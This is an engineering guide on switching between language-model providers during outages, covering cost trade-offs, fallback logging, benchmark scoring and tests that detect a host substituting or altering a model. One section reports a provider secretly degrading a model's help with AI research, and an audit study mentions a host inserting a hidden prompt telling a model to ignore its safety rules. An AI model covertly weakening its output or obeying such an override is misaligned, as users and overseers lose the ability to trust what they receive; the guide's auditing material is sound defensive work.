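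The work of switching models also depends on how the product uses the model. In Kim's data, the typical migration added 6 lines of code when the application only sent prompts, 63 when it was an agent, and 155 when it looked up documents for the model to use. It added 693 when the developer had fine-tuned the model, or trained it further on their own examples. That training doesn't carry over to a new model, so the developer has to repeat it, and few teams could do this during an outage.

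For most teams, staff time will cost more than the requests. If the shop asks three models 200 questions five times each, a program can send the 3,000 requests overnight. Grading 200 answers by hand takes ten hours at three minutes each, and someone has to update the questions whenever the policy changes.

For a small team, preparing a replacement may take more time than it saves. If the shop's assistant gets ten questions an hour, the 20 or so hours of downtime on Anthropic's API in early 2026 would have affected about 200 customers, and an employee could have answered them by email. Verint's system handles about 7,000 chats an hour, so the same downtime would have affected about 145,000 chats.

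The shop could instead prepare a reduced service that uses no language model. A page could show the returns policy, ordinary code could look up an order by its number, and a form could send everything else to staff. A programmer can test each part like any other web page. AWS's warning still applies, because if nobody has used the form for a year, its messages may go to the inbox of someone who has left. The shop should try the form every month.

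A reduced service suits a team that gets few requests, whose customers can wait a day for an answer, and whose errors would be expensive. It doesn't suit a translation tool, which can't work without a model. It also can't permanently replace a retired model. Even a team that plans to close its assistant during outages should store the primary model's answers to its 20 to 50 most important questions, because it will need them when the provider announces a retirement date.

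## Deciding whether to switch, and for which requests

When requests start to fail, an operator can sometimes keep the same model and change only the company that hosts it, so the prompts and the stored baseline still apply. For its customer-support agent, Fin, Intercom can reach Claude models through Anthropic, Amazon or Google, and OpenAI's models through OpenAI or Microsoft (Bhatt 2025, *Fin*). It switches to a similar model from another developer only if no host can serve the original, or if the remaining hosts lack capacity. Gradient Labs' *Building resilient agentic systems* also describes trying other hosts before other models, for an agent that serves banks' customers.

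If no host can serve the primary model, the operator has several options:

| Option | What speaks for it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | The model may return within minutes | Customers get no answer, for an unknown time |
| Show stored answers | Staff have already checked them | They cover only common questions and may be out of date |
| Use simpler software | Ordinary code can look up an order reliably | It can't handle unusual questions |
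| Hand requests to staff | People can judge unusual cases | The queue may grow quickly |
| Switch only low-risk uses | A bad answer does little harm | Someone has to know which uses are low-risk |
| Let the agent read but not act | It can find a parcel but can't issue a refund | It can still give wrong information |
| Switch everything | The whole service returns at once | Every use depends on an untested model |

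The shop could combine these options by letting the replacement answer product questions, looking up orders with ordinary code, and sending refund requests to staff. To stop the agent from issuing refunds, the engineer should remove its access to the refund function rather than rely on a prompt telling it not to.

It is hard to know when to wait. On 7 June 2026, Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, disabled all Anthropic models in its product and sent the requests to other providers. Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4368* (2026), a copy of Notion's notice, gives the time as 4:25 a.m. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for multiple models* (2026) lists the fault as resolved at 4:28 UTC. If both pages use UTC, Notion announced the switch three minutes before that. But Anthropic had been reporting errors since 3:31, and Notion couldn't have known that the fix was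 so close.

Staff can take over only if there are enough of them. Fin resolves up to 70% of conversations, according to Bhatt. At a company where it resolves 70%, staff normally handle the other 30%, so an outage would more than triple their work.

For some uses, the safest choice is to block the operation until the primary model returns. *AI Fallback Design Is an Architecture Problem, Not an Afterthought* (2026), a post on the engineer's blog tianpan.co, recommends this when a wrong or missing answer could corrupt data, breach security or cause irreversible harm. Its examples include fraud checks on payments. If the shop's model screens refunds for fraud, the shop should hold the refunds rather than pay them unscreened.

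### The break-even

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, put a price in dollars on each error and each missing answer. The price is what the organisation would pay to avoid one of them. Suppose an unanswered request costs the shop $0.50 and a bad answer costs $20. If p is the share of the replacement's answers that are bad, switching costs an average of $20 × p per request, and leaving requests unanswered costs $0.50. Switching therefore pays when:

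p < 0.50 / 20 = 0.025

If the replacement gives more than 2.5 bad answers per 100 requests, the shop would do better to give no answer. This count includes bad answers to requests the primary model would also have got wrong, because the alternative to the replacement is no answer.

"Bad" here means an answer that costs the shop about $20, such as a promise of money it doesn't owe. If it meant every imperfect answer, few models would pass. Even the model Verint chose after careful testing got about one in six test questions wrong.

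The limit is much stricter when the model can take actions. If a bad action costs $5,000, switching is worthwhile only if the replacement takes fewer than 1 bad action per 10,000 requests. A model could easily meet the first limit but not this one, so it can make sense to let the replacement answer questions but not issue refunds. A few dozen test questions can't show that bad actions are this rare.

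The $0.50 cost of a missing answer also depends on what else the shop could do. If an employee can answer the customer's email the next morning, a missing answer might cost only $0.10, and the limit falls to 0.5 bad answers per 100. The operator should compare the switch with its best alternative, which may be a later reply from an employee instead of no reply.

The calculation is accurate only if each further bad answer costs the same, but a thousand customers given the same false promise could bring a lawsuit that one customer wouldn't. The operator must also estimate p, which is difficult for an untested model. Zellinger and Thomson suggest trying a range of prices when the true ones are uncertain. If a bad answer costs between $10 and $40, the limit is 5 per 100 at the lowest price and 1.25 per 100 at the highest. A replacement that probably stays below 1.25 per 100 is worth using at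 any price in that range.

A bigger assumption is that the costs can be compared at all. Zellinger and Thomson estimate the cost of a wrong medical diagnosis from malpractice lawsuits. They multiply an average payout of about $500,000 by the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit, about 1 in 1,500, to get $333. This is the cost to the doctor, and it leaves out the harm to patients who never sue. A clinic that used this figure in the break-even would accept a lot of harm to patients in exchange for a little convenience. Where a bad answer could injure someone, a fixed rule such as "a nurse reads every answer" is safer than relying on a dollar estimate. But the clinic still has to consider the patients who could be injured because they get no answer.

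### Why duration matters

A larger service with the same prices might handle 10,000 requests an hour, so an outage would cost it $5,000 an hour in unanswered requests. If the primary model gives almost no bad answers and the replacement gives bad answers to an additional 2% of requests, those 200 bad answers would cost $4,000 an hour. Switching would therefore save $1,000 an hour while the outage lasts.

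An operator who was right to switch can still lose money by switching back late. Once the primary model is back, the replacement no longer provides a benefit, but its bad answers still cost $4,000 an hour. Switching saves the service $3,000 over a three-hour outage, and staying on the replacement for another 45 minutes wipes that out. If nobody switches back for a day, the bad answers cost $96,000.

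Sometimes the primary model is unavailable for a long time. Six days after its brief switch in June, Notion disabled Fable 5 because of the US government's order, and it closed that incident 18 days and 19 hours later, according to Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026). In a case like this, a replacement is still better than nothing, but after a day or two the operator has had time to test several models and adjust its prompts, so lack of time no longer justifies using an untested one.

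### How three companies switch

GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, publishes the instructions its engineers follow when a model provider fails. For code generation, an engineer types one command to turn on a feature flag (a setting that changes how software behaves without a new release), and requests go to the backup model. A second command switches back. For code completion, which finishes the line a programmer is typing, a flag with a similar name doesn't change the model. Instead, the engineer has to edit each host's share of traffic and release the change. Someone who set the wrong flag in a hurry might believe the switch had worked.

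The instructions include a way to check which model is serving completions, and they warn that quality and speed differ if Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaces Codestral, the usual completion model. But they list no test of the answers before or after the switch. Google's platform can also carry only about 40% of peak completion traffic in Europe, so many requests would fail if GitLab moved everything there at a busy time.

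GitLab's *AI Gateway* describes another procedure that lets engineers change the model for one feature at a time in about two to five minutes, compared with 30 to 60 minutes for a normal release. They log the change in a formal request and remove it by hand after the outage. Under the instructions, they can usually wait for the next scheduled release for the removal to take effect. Waiting does little harm in GitLab's main example, which moves the same Claude model from Google's platform to Amazon's, but with a different model it could do more harm than the outage did.

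ZenBusiness, which helps people start small companies, describes a simpler control in *Mitigating LLM Outages*. A single setting, the "Big Red Button", sends every request to one chosen model. On 29 September 2025, errors rose sharply just after the company's engineers had released a change of their own, so they first suspected that change. When they saw on Google's status page that Gemini was down, they moved all requests to GPT-4o, and the errors disappeared.

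ZenBusiness reports no other check on the result. Answers became slower, and the engineers acknowledge that prompts written for Gemini would probably behave differently on GPT-4o. The button also redirects requests for models that still work, so any request meant for another OpenAI model would have gone to GPT-4o for no benefit. ZenBusiness planned to give each model its own backup and to test prompts on a second provider's model in advance.

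In *Slack AI: The Path to Multi-Cloud*, published on 28 May 2026, the workplace messaging company Slack describes how it switches between AI models. Each AI feature has a main model, chosen using Slack's internal quality measurements, and backup models in a set order. A circuit breaker, software that stops sending requests to a failing service, automatically moves traffic to a backup when the first words of an answer arrive too late, server errors rise or responses become too slow. It keeps sending a few requests to the failed model and gradually returns the rest as that model recovers.

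Slack also lists a downward trend in customer feedback as a reason to change models. This is the only signal in the three companies' accounts that depends on what users think of the answers. It is probably slow, since people have to read and rate answers before a trend appears, and Slack doesn't report how well it works. Slack's customers don't know when a backup is answering, so they have no reason to check its answers more carefully. During a fault on 30 June 2026, GitLab instead advised users to select Claude Sonnet 4.5 for code completion themselves, according to Pingoru's *GitLab incident* (2026), a copy of GitLab's status notes.

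Automatic switching is much faster than manual switching. Wang (2025), in *Your LLM provider will go down, but you don’t have to*, reports that Assembled, a customer-support software company, cut its switching time from more than five minutes to a fraction of a second. Automatic switching also covers partial faults, in which 2% to 5% of requests fail for ten minutes, too few to justify a manual switch. During one outage of several hours, fewer than 0.001% of requests failed, not counting those that got bad answers.

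An automatic switch also needs to switch back automatically. Salesforce's *When LLMs Go Down, Ensure Your Agents Stay Up* describes a system that moves all traffic to a backup when at least 40% of requests to OpenAI fail within 60 seconds, and moves it back after 20 minutes if OpenAI has recovered. The backup is the same model on Microsoft's platform, so Salesforce takes less risk with quality than Assembled, which may switch from a GPT model to Claude. Assembled tests each prompt on at least the first two providers in its order, which adds 20% to 30% to the time it spends developing prompts.

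### Switching first and testing afterwards

ZenBusiness's engineers defend their button by saying that "something is better than nothing". This is a good argument when a wrong answer would do little harm. An outage does certain harm that grows by the minute, while a switch might do none. Full tests can take longer than the outage. Many replacements are also good enough, as most of Verint's candidates were.

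AWS cautions that a backup kept for emergencies probably has some disadvantage, because engineers would normally use it all the time if it were more dependable than the main system. For language models, the disadvantage may be small, such as a higher price or slower answers. But it can also be a lack of capacity, as with GitLab's completions, or prompts that nobody has tried on the replacement.

The argument for switching first fails when the harm can't be undone. If a test on Sunday reveals a wrong answer about delivery times, the shop can write to the customer, but it can't easily recover $5,000 that an agent paid to a fraudster on Saturday. The argument also depends on someone running the tests later. Once the errors stop, the engineer has less reason to hurry, and Kim found few signs of testing.

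Operators often have time for a short test even in an emergency. Sending twenty stored questions and reading the answers takes a few minutes, and would show if the replacement can't produce the right format. An operator who has already tested a shortlist of replacements can skip this step for the uses those tests covered.

### A decision that expires

A speaker in a 2026 conference talk published by AI Engineer (2026) argues that a gateway can't maximise availability, speed, safeguards and cost all at once when a provider fails, so the owners of each application have to choose what to give up. At the shop, the head of customer support knows better than the engineer what a wrong promise costs. A short record makes that choice explicit:

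| Entry | Example from the shop |
|---|---|
| Reason and time | Primary model returning errors, Saturday 20:40 |
| Approved by | Head of customer support |
| Uses switched | Questions about products, delivery and returns |
| Uses held back | Refunds and complaints, which go to staff |
| Tests done | Twenty stored questions |
| Tests skipped | Harmful requests, long conversations |
| Way back | On-call engineer restores the old model and prompt |
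| Approval expires | Monday 10:00, or when the primary model recovers, if sooner |

The US Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other agencies in April 2026, allows a bank with an urgent need to use a model before validation is complete. The bank should then tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The guidance isn't binding and excludes generative AI, so it is only a useful precedent for language models.

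*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) binds financial firms and covers all changes to their software and systems, which probably includes replacing a model. The people who approve a change must be independent of those who request it and carry it out. Firms must also document emergency changes, then reassess and approve them afterwards. The article on these changes sets no deadline for this approval, so giving each emergency change an expiry time would fill the gap.

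A small team may not be able to reach a second person on a Saturday night, so the head of customer support can approve certain switches in advance for the engineer to make alone. An automatic fallback needs the same advance approval, and its expiry time counts from when the fallback takes over.

The right expiry time depends on traffic. At ten questions an hour, 2% extra bad answers would cost the shop $4 an hour, or about $150 from Saturday evening to Monday morning, so it can reasonably wait until Monday to review the switch. Once its primary model was back, the larger service would lose that much in just over two minutes, so it needs someone to review the switch that night.

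The operator also has to decide what happens if the replacement's approved time runs out and nobody renews it. If the replacement keeps running, the expiry time has no effect. The shop's software could alert the head of customer support an hour before expiry. If nobody renews, it could return to the primary model or, if that still isn't working, to the order lookup and contact form. For product descriptions that staff read before publication, a reminder is enough.

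## Recording which model answered

The shop's record of Saturday's switch shows when it happened and which uses it covered, but not which model wrote a particular answer. The shop also needs to log which model answered each request, because an automatic fallback can move some requests and not others, then move them back minutes later. If a customer complains on Wednesday that the assistant promised her a refund, the shop needs to know which model made the promise before it can decide whether to fix the replacement's prompt, warn other customers whom the replacement answered, or look for a fault unrelated to the switch.

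A missing model name also distorts averages. Suppose that over the weekend the primary model answers 800 requests and gets 90% right, while the replacement answers 200 and gets 60% right. Together that is 840 right answers out of 1,000, or 84%. If s is the replacement's share of the requests:

Blended rate = (1 − s) × primary model's rate + s × replacement's rate

If the log records the model's name, the shop can see that the replacement gets four answers in ten wrong. Otherwise it sees only that the assistant is six points worse than last week, which it might blame on harder questions. The overall rate of correct answers can also change when neither model does. If the replacement's share of answers falls from 20% to 5%, the overall rate rises to 88.5%, and someone may conclude that a new prompt is working.

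The same mistake can distort a baseline. If the shop builds one from these logs and attributes every answer to the primary model, the baseline is 84% instead of 90%. The replacement's 30-point drop then looks like a 24-point drop.

### What to log

| Field | Example from the shop | What is unclear without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time and conversation number | Saturday 20:52, conversation 4417 | Where in a conversation the model changed |
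| Model requested | Claude Opus 5.5 | Whether a switch happened |
| Model that answered | GPT-5.4 | Which model made a mistake |
| Version | The full name in the response, with any date | Whether the provider has since updated the model |
| Provider | OpenAI's model on Microsoft's platform | Whether the host caused the fault |
| Prompt version | Returns prompt 14 | Whether a new prompt caused the change |
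| Settings | No reasoning, 800-token limit | Whether a default changed with the model |
| Reason for the switch | Outage, safety block or manual choice | Whether the replacement got unusual requests |

The log should take the name of the model that answered from the response. An application that copies the name from its own settings would record "Claude Opus 5.5" for every GPT-5.4 answer. If the response doesn't include a model name, the entry should be "unknown". The bill can serve as a rough check, since a charge for a model that appears nowhere in the log shows that the log is incomplete. For example, Anthropic charges separately for an Opus answer to a blocked Fable request, at Opus's rates.

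The reason for a switch matters because it can affect which requests the replacement gets. During an outage, the replacement gets whatever customers ask, but after a safety block it gets the requests that a classifier flagged, which may be harder than the rest. If the shop mixed these cases, it might blame the replacement for poor answers that were due to harder questions.

### Two models under the name Claude Fable 5

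A customer who asks for Claude Fable 5 may get an answer from an Opus model if safety classifiers block the request. According to the safety report Anthropic published with Fable (*System Card*, 2026), the web, desktop and mobile apps show a notice when this happens. The API records an automatic switch in the response object, and some other interfaces record it as a session event.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer's text. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that evaluators had to search the logs to separate the two models' work. Anyone who saved only the answers would have credited Fable 5 with answers from Opus 4.8. Anthropic's current help page says its apps, including Claude Code, label each response from a switched model with the name of the model that answered.

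Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, avoided the problem in a test of coding agents, because their gateway recorded the model that served every request. Fable 5 made 801 attempts at programming tasks, with Opus 4.8 as its fallback:

| Model that answered | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 throughout | 72.4% |
| Both models | 14.7% |
| Opus 4.8 throughout | 12.9% |

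At least one fallback answer appeared in 27.6% of the attempts. Both models took part in about 118 attempts, and a log with one model name per attempt would have mislabelled all of them. Opus 4.8 served 29.9% of all requests, so anyone who reports a fallback share should state whether it counts attempts or requests.

Anthropic had reported fallbacks in 20.9% of attempts on the same tasks. It used different agent software, so the two shares needn't match. But an operator who relied on Anthropic's figure would have expected about a quarter fewer affected attempts than Davidovich and colleagues found.

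A fallback model can also refuse. In a protein-design task, Opus 4.8 was already answering every request when it refused to continue. The gateway received the refusal as an ordinary successful response, so it did not retry the request.

### How evaluators scored the mixture

Anthropic reports that on those programming tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1), Fable 5 with its fallbacks scored 84.3%, Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%, and Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, scored 88.0%. The 84.3% combines the attempts Fable 5 finished alone with those that used a fallback, and very different pairs of scores could produce it. If Fable 5 alone scored 88%, the attempts with a fallback scored only about 70%. If those attempts matched Opus 4.8's usual 82.7%, Fable 5 alone scored about 84.7%. Determining which is closer to the truth requires a record of each attempt.

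*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes three ways in which independent evaluators handled this:

| Evaluator | Treatment of fallback answers | Result for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Counted them as Fable 5's | 64.9 on its index, first place |
| Vals AI | Published one score that counted them and one that treated every refusal as a failure | 75.14% and 74.92% overall |
| Agents' Last Exam | Separated the tasks that Fable 5 answered alone | 22.8% alone, 17.6% with Opus 4.8's help, 22.0% combined |

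Vals AI's two overall scores differ by less than a quarter of a point, but the gap is much larger on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% on it with fallback answers and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th.

The right score depends on how the operator uses the model. The blended score fits a business that has turned on the fallback. A business that calls the API without a fallback gets the refusals, so the lower science score is closer to what its users will see. A company that wants to know how well Fable 5 writes code needs its score on the tasks it answered alone, and other models' scores on the same tasks. On that part of Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 scored 23.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 15.8%.

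The article reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, but the combined score of 22.0% implies that Opus 4.8 helped with only about 15%. The 35% and 15% figures probably count different things.

### Limits that a model name would not reveal

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it limited the model's help with some AI research, such as building systems that train large models or designing chips for them. According to the original system card, users would not see these limits. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the card's statement that Fable 5 "will not fall back to a different model".

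Instead, Anthropic would make Fable 5 itself less effective. According to the card, it could do this by, for example, changing the user's prompt, adding steering vectors (numbers that push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction), or using a small amount of extra training that adjusts only a few parameters.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. But if those organisations accounted for all of the affected traffic and each sent an average number of requests, the limits would affect at least 30% of their requests.

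Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling", according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Others saw the policy as an attempt to hold back competitors, since Anthropic could still use its best model for its own research.

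By 10 June, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limits visible. Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) gives the company's explanation. Users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust and takes time to build. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and affect fewer harmless requests, and using one let Anthropic release the model sooner. Anthropic concluded that this was "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more harmless requests blocked after the change. Willison welcomed the visibility but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this group of restrictions altogether.

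Under the new rule, flagged requests went to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and the API returned a reason for the refusal. Flagged requests now go to Opus 5.

Reports differ on whether another model answered requests under the original rule. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* says that Fable 5 quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model. The original system card says the opposite, as does the 11 June version. The later version describes the first limits as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", which Anthropic then replaced with forwarding requests to a less capable model. It adds that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, which also suggests that Anthropic altered the model rather than substituting another. Engadget's description fits the later rule better, except that the later fallback was visible. The evidence against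 Engadget's account all comes from Anthropic, which hasn't said which of the three methods it used.

The difference matters to customers because their logs would have shown the correct model name. A company comparing models for work on training software could have recorded "Claude Fable 5" and concluded that the model was bad at that work. Only Anthropic could have recorded that it had limited the model's answer.

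### Testing an endpoint from outside

A log is also accurate only if the provider returns the right model name. A provider may send some requests to a cheaper model, compress the model to save money, or update it without changing its name. Researchers have developed several ways for outsiders to test for these changes.

One method is to compare output distributions. The tester sends the same prompts many times on two occasions, or to two endpoints, and checks whether the two sets of answers differ more than chance would explain. A common version, called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), counts the positions at which two answers have different characters. The tester then shuffles the answers between the sets hundreds of times to see how often chance alone produces a difference as large. The method needs only the text of the answers, so an organization with enough stored answers from its primary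 model could use it on a closed model such as Claude.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that requires a trusted copy of the model on the tester's own computer. For each of 100 prompts, the tester gets one answer from the API and 100 from the local copy. The local copy scores each answer by how far down its list of likely next tokens the answer's tokens appear. The tester then finds where the API answer's score falls among the 100 local scores. Over the 100 prompts, these positions spread evenly from lowest to highest if the models are the same, and bunch together if the models or their settings differ.

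*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (December 2025) describes a method in which the tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and records the log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the tester compares averages over several requests and uses the same kind of shuffling to rule out chance.

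Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, published in October, look for a small share of answers from another model. Their method also needs the model's weights, and it has four steps:

1. Collect 200 answers from the API, and have a local copy of the claimed model calculate how surprising each one is, compared with what it would normally write.
2. Adjust the local copy's temperature setting until the scores of the whole batch centre on zero. This allows for a host that uses different settings with the right model.
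3. Count the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising.
4. Raise an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold, which the tester sets by running the local copy under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings.

In one comparison with short answers, the threshold was 7, so at least 8 of the 200 answers would have to look unusual to raise an alarm. If a host replaced 10% of the answers, about 20 would come from the other model.

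The published results use different measures and different models, so the detection column in this table doesn't rank the methods:

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output distributions (MMD) | Text and earlier or reference answers | $146 a year for hourly checks | 0.67 on small changes, where 0.5 is guessing | 8% to 14% for the same model on another chip |
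| Rank-based uniformity test | Text and the model's weights | 100 API answers and 10,000 local ones per test | Average detection of 39% to 64% for 4-bit copies, 5% to 13% for 8-bit | 6% to 9% for the same model on another chip |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities from the API | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | 0.92 on small changes, where 0.5 is guessing | Unknown on live endpoints |
| API-TAIL | Text and the model's weights | Under $0.16 and 2 to 8 minutes on one graphics chip per test | At least 69% in 13 of 16 comparisons, with 10% of answers replaced | At most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints |

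The 4-bit and 8-bit copies are compressed, storing each weight less precisely. Zhu and colleagues averaged detection over every possible share of replaced answers, from none to all, so even a perfect test would fail at the lowest shares. The test scored much higher, at 86% to 90%, when the provider had added a hidden prompt telling the model to ignore its safety rules.

Log-probability tracking is the cheapest by far, but only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. To limit false alarms, the researchers flagged only shifts at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's recent average. The false-alarm rate on live endpoints is still unknown, because nobody could confirm which of the 37 suspected changes were real.

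### What sets off an alarm

Differences in formatting can look like a different model. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on Hugging Face's service, the MMD test raised an alarm in every trial because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. Restoring the space lowered the rate to 21%. Their own test had raised an alarm in only 19% of trials before this fix.

Host settings cause the same difficulty. Zhu and colleagues' test flagged Llama-3.2-3B in 96% of trials at one host and 99% at another, but this doesn't prove that either host used another model. API-TAIL wrongly flagged the developer's own endpoint in 27% of tests when Mei and colleagues' list of legitimate settings omitted those that discourage repetition. They also adjusted MMD and the rank-based test to tolerate ordinary differences in settings. With 200 requests, neither adjusted test then detected that 10%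 of the answers came from another model. A host that sends every request to another model should be easier to catch.

API-TAIL, too, could miss a host moving customers back one version. In tests on long answers with default settings, it raised an alarm at most 7% of the time, even when the previous release of Qwen, served by its developer, had replaced a quarter of the answers.

If the shop moves an open model to a new host during an outage, API-TAIL is a reasonable check that the host runs the model it advertises. For a closed model, the shop can use log-probability tracking if the provider returns the probabilities. Otherwise, the shop can compare new answers with stored ones.

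None of these methods shows whether the product got worse. Log-probability tracking can detect a single step of extra training, which customers may never notice, and it can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. The lack of an alarm is also weak evidence that nothing changed. Anthropic's hidden limits applied only to certain research requests, so sending the letter "x" every hour would probably never have revealed them. After an alarm, the shop still has to run its evaluation set to see whether quality fell. The date of the alarm shows which log entries to compare.

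## Testing the replacement in the first hours

Once the replacement is answering customers, the shop's engineer can test it on the stored requests and compare its answers with the primary model's. Running the quickest tests first makes sense because they find the faults that affect every request.

| Test | Rough time | What a good result rules out | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and tool calls, 20 to 50 requests | Minutes | Answers the software often can't read | Wrong answers in the right format |
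| Paired comparison with the baseline, several hundred requests | Under an hour | A large loss of quality | A small loss, or a loss on other kinds of request |
| Safety tests, 300 requests or more | One to two hours | Common harmful behaviour | Rare harm and new kinds of attack |
| A person reads the disagreements | About two hours for 40 | Grading mistakes in those answers | Mistakes that both models make |

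The tests are ordered by how quickly they can be run, not by importance. If the replacement could issue refunds, the safety tests should be finished before it gets access to the refund function, however long they take.

### Format and tool calls

The engineer sends the requests through the shop's own software and checks that the parser reads every answer, that no field is missing and that no answer was cut off at the length limit. A general format checker isn't enough, because well-formed output can still break the program that receives it. This could happen with either problem that *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found in a small manual trial of Claude versions on programming tasks, where Opus 4.5 wrapped its outputs in extra metadata and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python.

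A program can check some aspects of style just as quickly. Casey and colleagues searched Verint's answers for unwanted phrases such as "according to" and counted the words. They found that Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode raised the share of badly styled answers from 2.1% to 7.5%.

For tool calls, the engineer can borrow a check that the developer of the Kimi models wrote for companies that host them. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes two measures: whether the model calls tools on the right requests, and whether the details it passes to the tool have the required structure. The first is an F1 score. Suppose the primary model looked up an order on 60 of 100 stored requests, and the replacement does so on 55, of which 50 are the same:

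F1 = 2 × 50 / (60 + 55) = 0.87

EvalScope's *k2 verifier*, a version of this check in a public testing toolkit, gives 0.73 as a rough pass mark. That mark is for comparing one model across different hosts, so it is of little use for judging how alike two different models should be. The shop learns more from the ten requests where the replacement skipped the lookup.

Passing these checks is only weak evidence that the answers are correct. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from documents into a fixed structure. GPT-5.4 followed the structure 99.3% of the time but filled in only 79.8% of the values correctly. Nemotron-3-Nano-30B followed the structure more often than GLM-4.7 (98.7% against 96.5%) but got fewer values right (74.7% against 80.4%), so anyone choosing between them on format alone would have picked the less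 accurate model. The scoring was harsh, counting "United States" as wrong where the expected answer was "American", but it was equally harsh on every model.

A setting that forces the model to follow the required structure can fix format failures but leave the answers wrong. In one experiment with small models, *The Constraint Tax* (2026) reports that forcing raised the share of valid answers from 70% to 99%, but the share that were both valid and correct rose only from 24.5% to 26.8%. Most of the newly valid answers were wrong, and they no longer caused an error that someone might notice. In a separate test of tool calls, every output was valid with or without forcing, but accuracy was 43.5 points lower with it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found no such loss for Llama and Mistral models that already wrote valid calls. The effect evidently depends on the model, so an engineer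 who plans to use the setting should turn it on before the quality test.

### Comparing the two models request by request

Suppose the shop has 400 stored requests, each with a graded answer from the primary model, and sends them all to the replacement:

| | Replacement right | Replacement wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary right | 300 | 28 | 328 |
| Primary wrong | 12 | 60 | 72 |
| Total | 312 | 88 | 400 |

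Accuracy falls from 82% to 78%. To judge whether this could be luck, the engineer can ignore the 360 requests that both models got right or both got wrong, because they don't favour either model. If the two models were equally good, each of the other 40 requests would be as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Of those 40, 28 went from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right.

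The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test based on this idea in 1947. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, a paper from Amazon, use an exact, one-sided version. It is exact because it calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly instead of approximating them, and one-sided because it looks only for losses. Let b be the number of requests that went from right to wrong, c the number that went from wrong to right, and n = b + c. Then:

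p = [C(n, b) + C(n, b + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For b = 28 and c = 12, p is about 0.008, meaning that if the models were equally good, a split at least this bad would happen about 8 times in 1,000. By the usual 5% standard, the replacement is worse.

An engineer who compares 82% with 78% as if they came from two separate sets of 400 requests gets a p-value of about 0.08 and misses the loss. That calculation allows for one model getting harder requests by chance, which can't happen when both answer the same ones. It therefore puts the standard error of the difference at 2.8 points instead of about 1.6. Across 40 comparisons between public models, Kotawala's *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the paired test typically needed less than half as many questions as the usual formula for separate sets.

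The coin-toss argument fails if the shop chose its questions using the same answers it stored as the baseline. Suppose the primary model answers a question correctly nine times in ten, and the shop keeps the question because the stored answer was right. The replacement can only match that answer or do worse, so even an equally good model would look worse. The shop can avoid this by choosing the questions first and then recording fresh answers for the baseline.

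If the shop stored five answers to each of 80 questions, it can average each model's score on each question rather than count 400 separate requests, because answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together. A program then randomly decides, for each question, whether to swap the two models' scores. It repeats this thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled scores show a loss at least as large as the real one. Kübler and colleagues recommend a shuffling test for any score that isn't simply right or wrong.

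### What the test detected at Amazon

Kübler and colleagues tested whether changes that make a model cheaper to run also make it worse. They first tried four changes to Llama-3.1 8B that in theory should make no difference: running it again, using other serving software, using one chip instead of eight, and using an older type of chip. Across 25,282 questions from six public test sets, each change flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of the results between right and wrong. The gains and losses roughly balanced, and the test did not detect a decline.

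They then tested compressed versions. One used less precise numbers for part of the model's calculations and lost 0.79 points, with 1,241 questions going from right to wrong and 1,042 going from wrong to right. The chance of a split that uneven between equally good models is about 1 in 60,000. Another compressed version flipped 8.7% of results, compared with 9.0% for the first, yet scored slightly higher than the original. The sign that a model is worse is therefore an excess of right-to-wrong flips over wrong-to-right ones, rather than a high flip rate.

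The smallest loss that Kübler and colleagues highlight is 0.3 points, on Llama-3.3 70B with 20,282 questions. The evidence for it is fairly thin, because the main test gave a p-value of 0.025 but one of two alternative ways of combining the test sets gave 0.076. They counted a model as worse if any of the three p-values was below 0.05, which allows false alarms up to 15% of the time.

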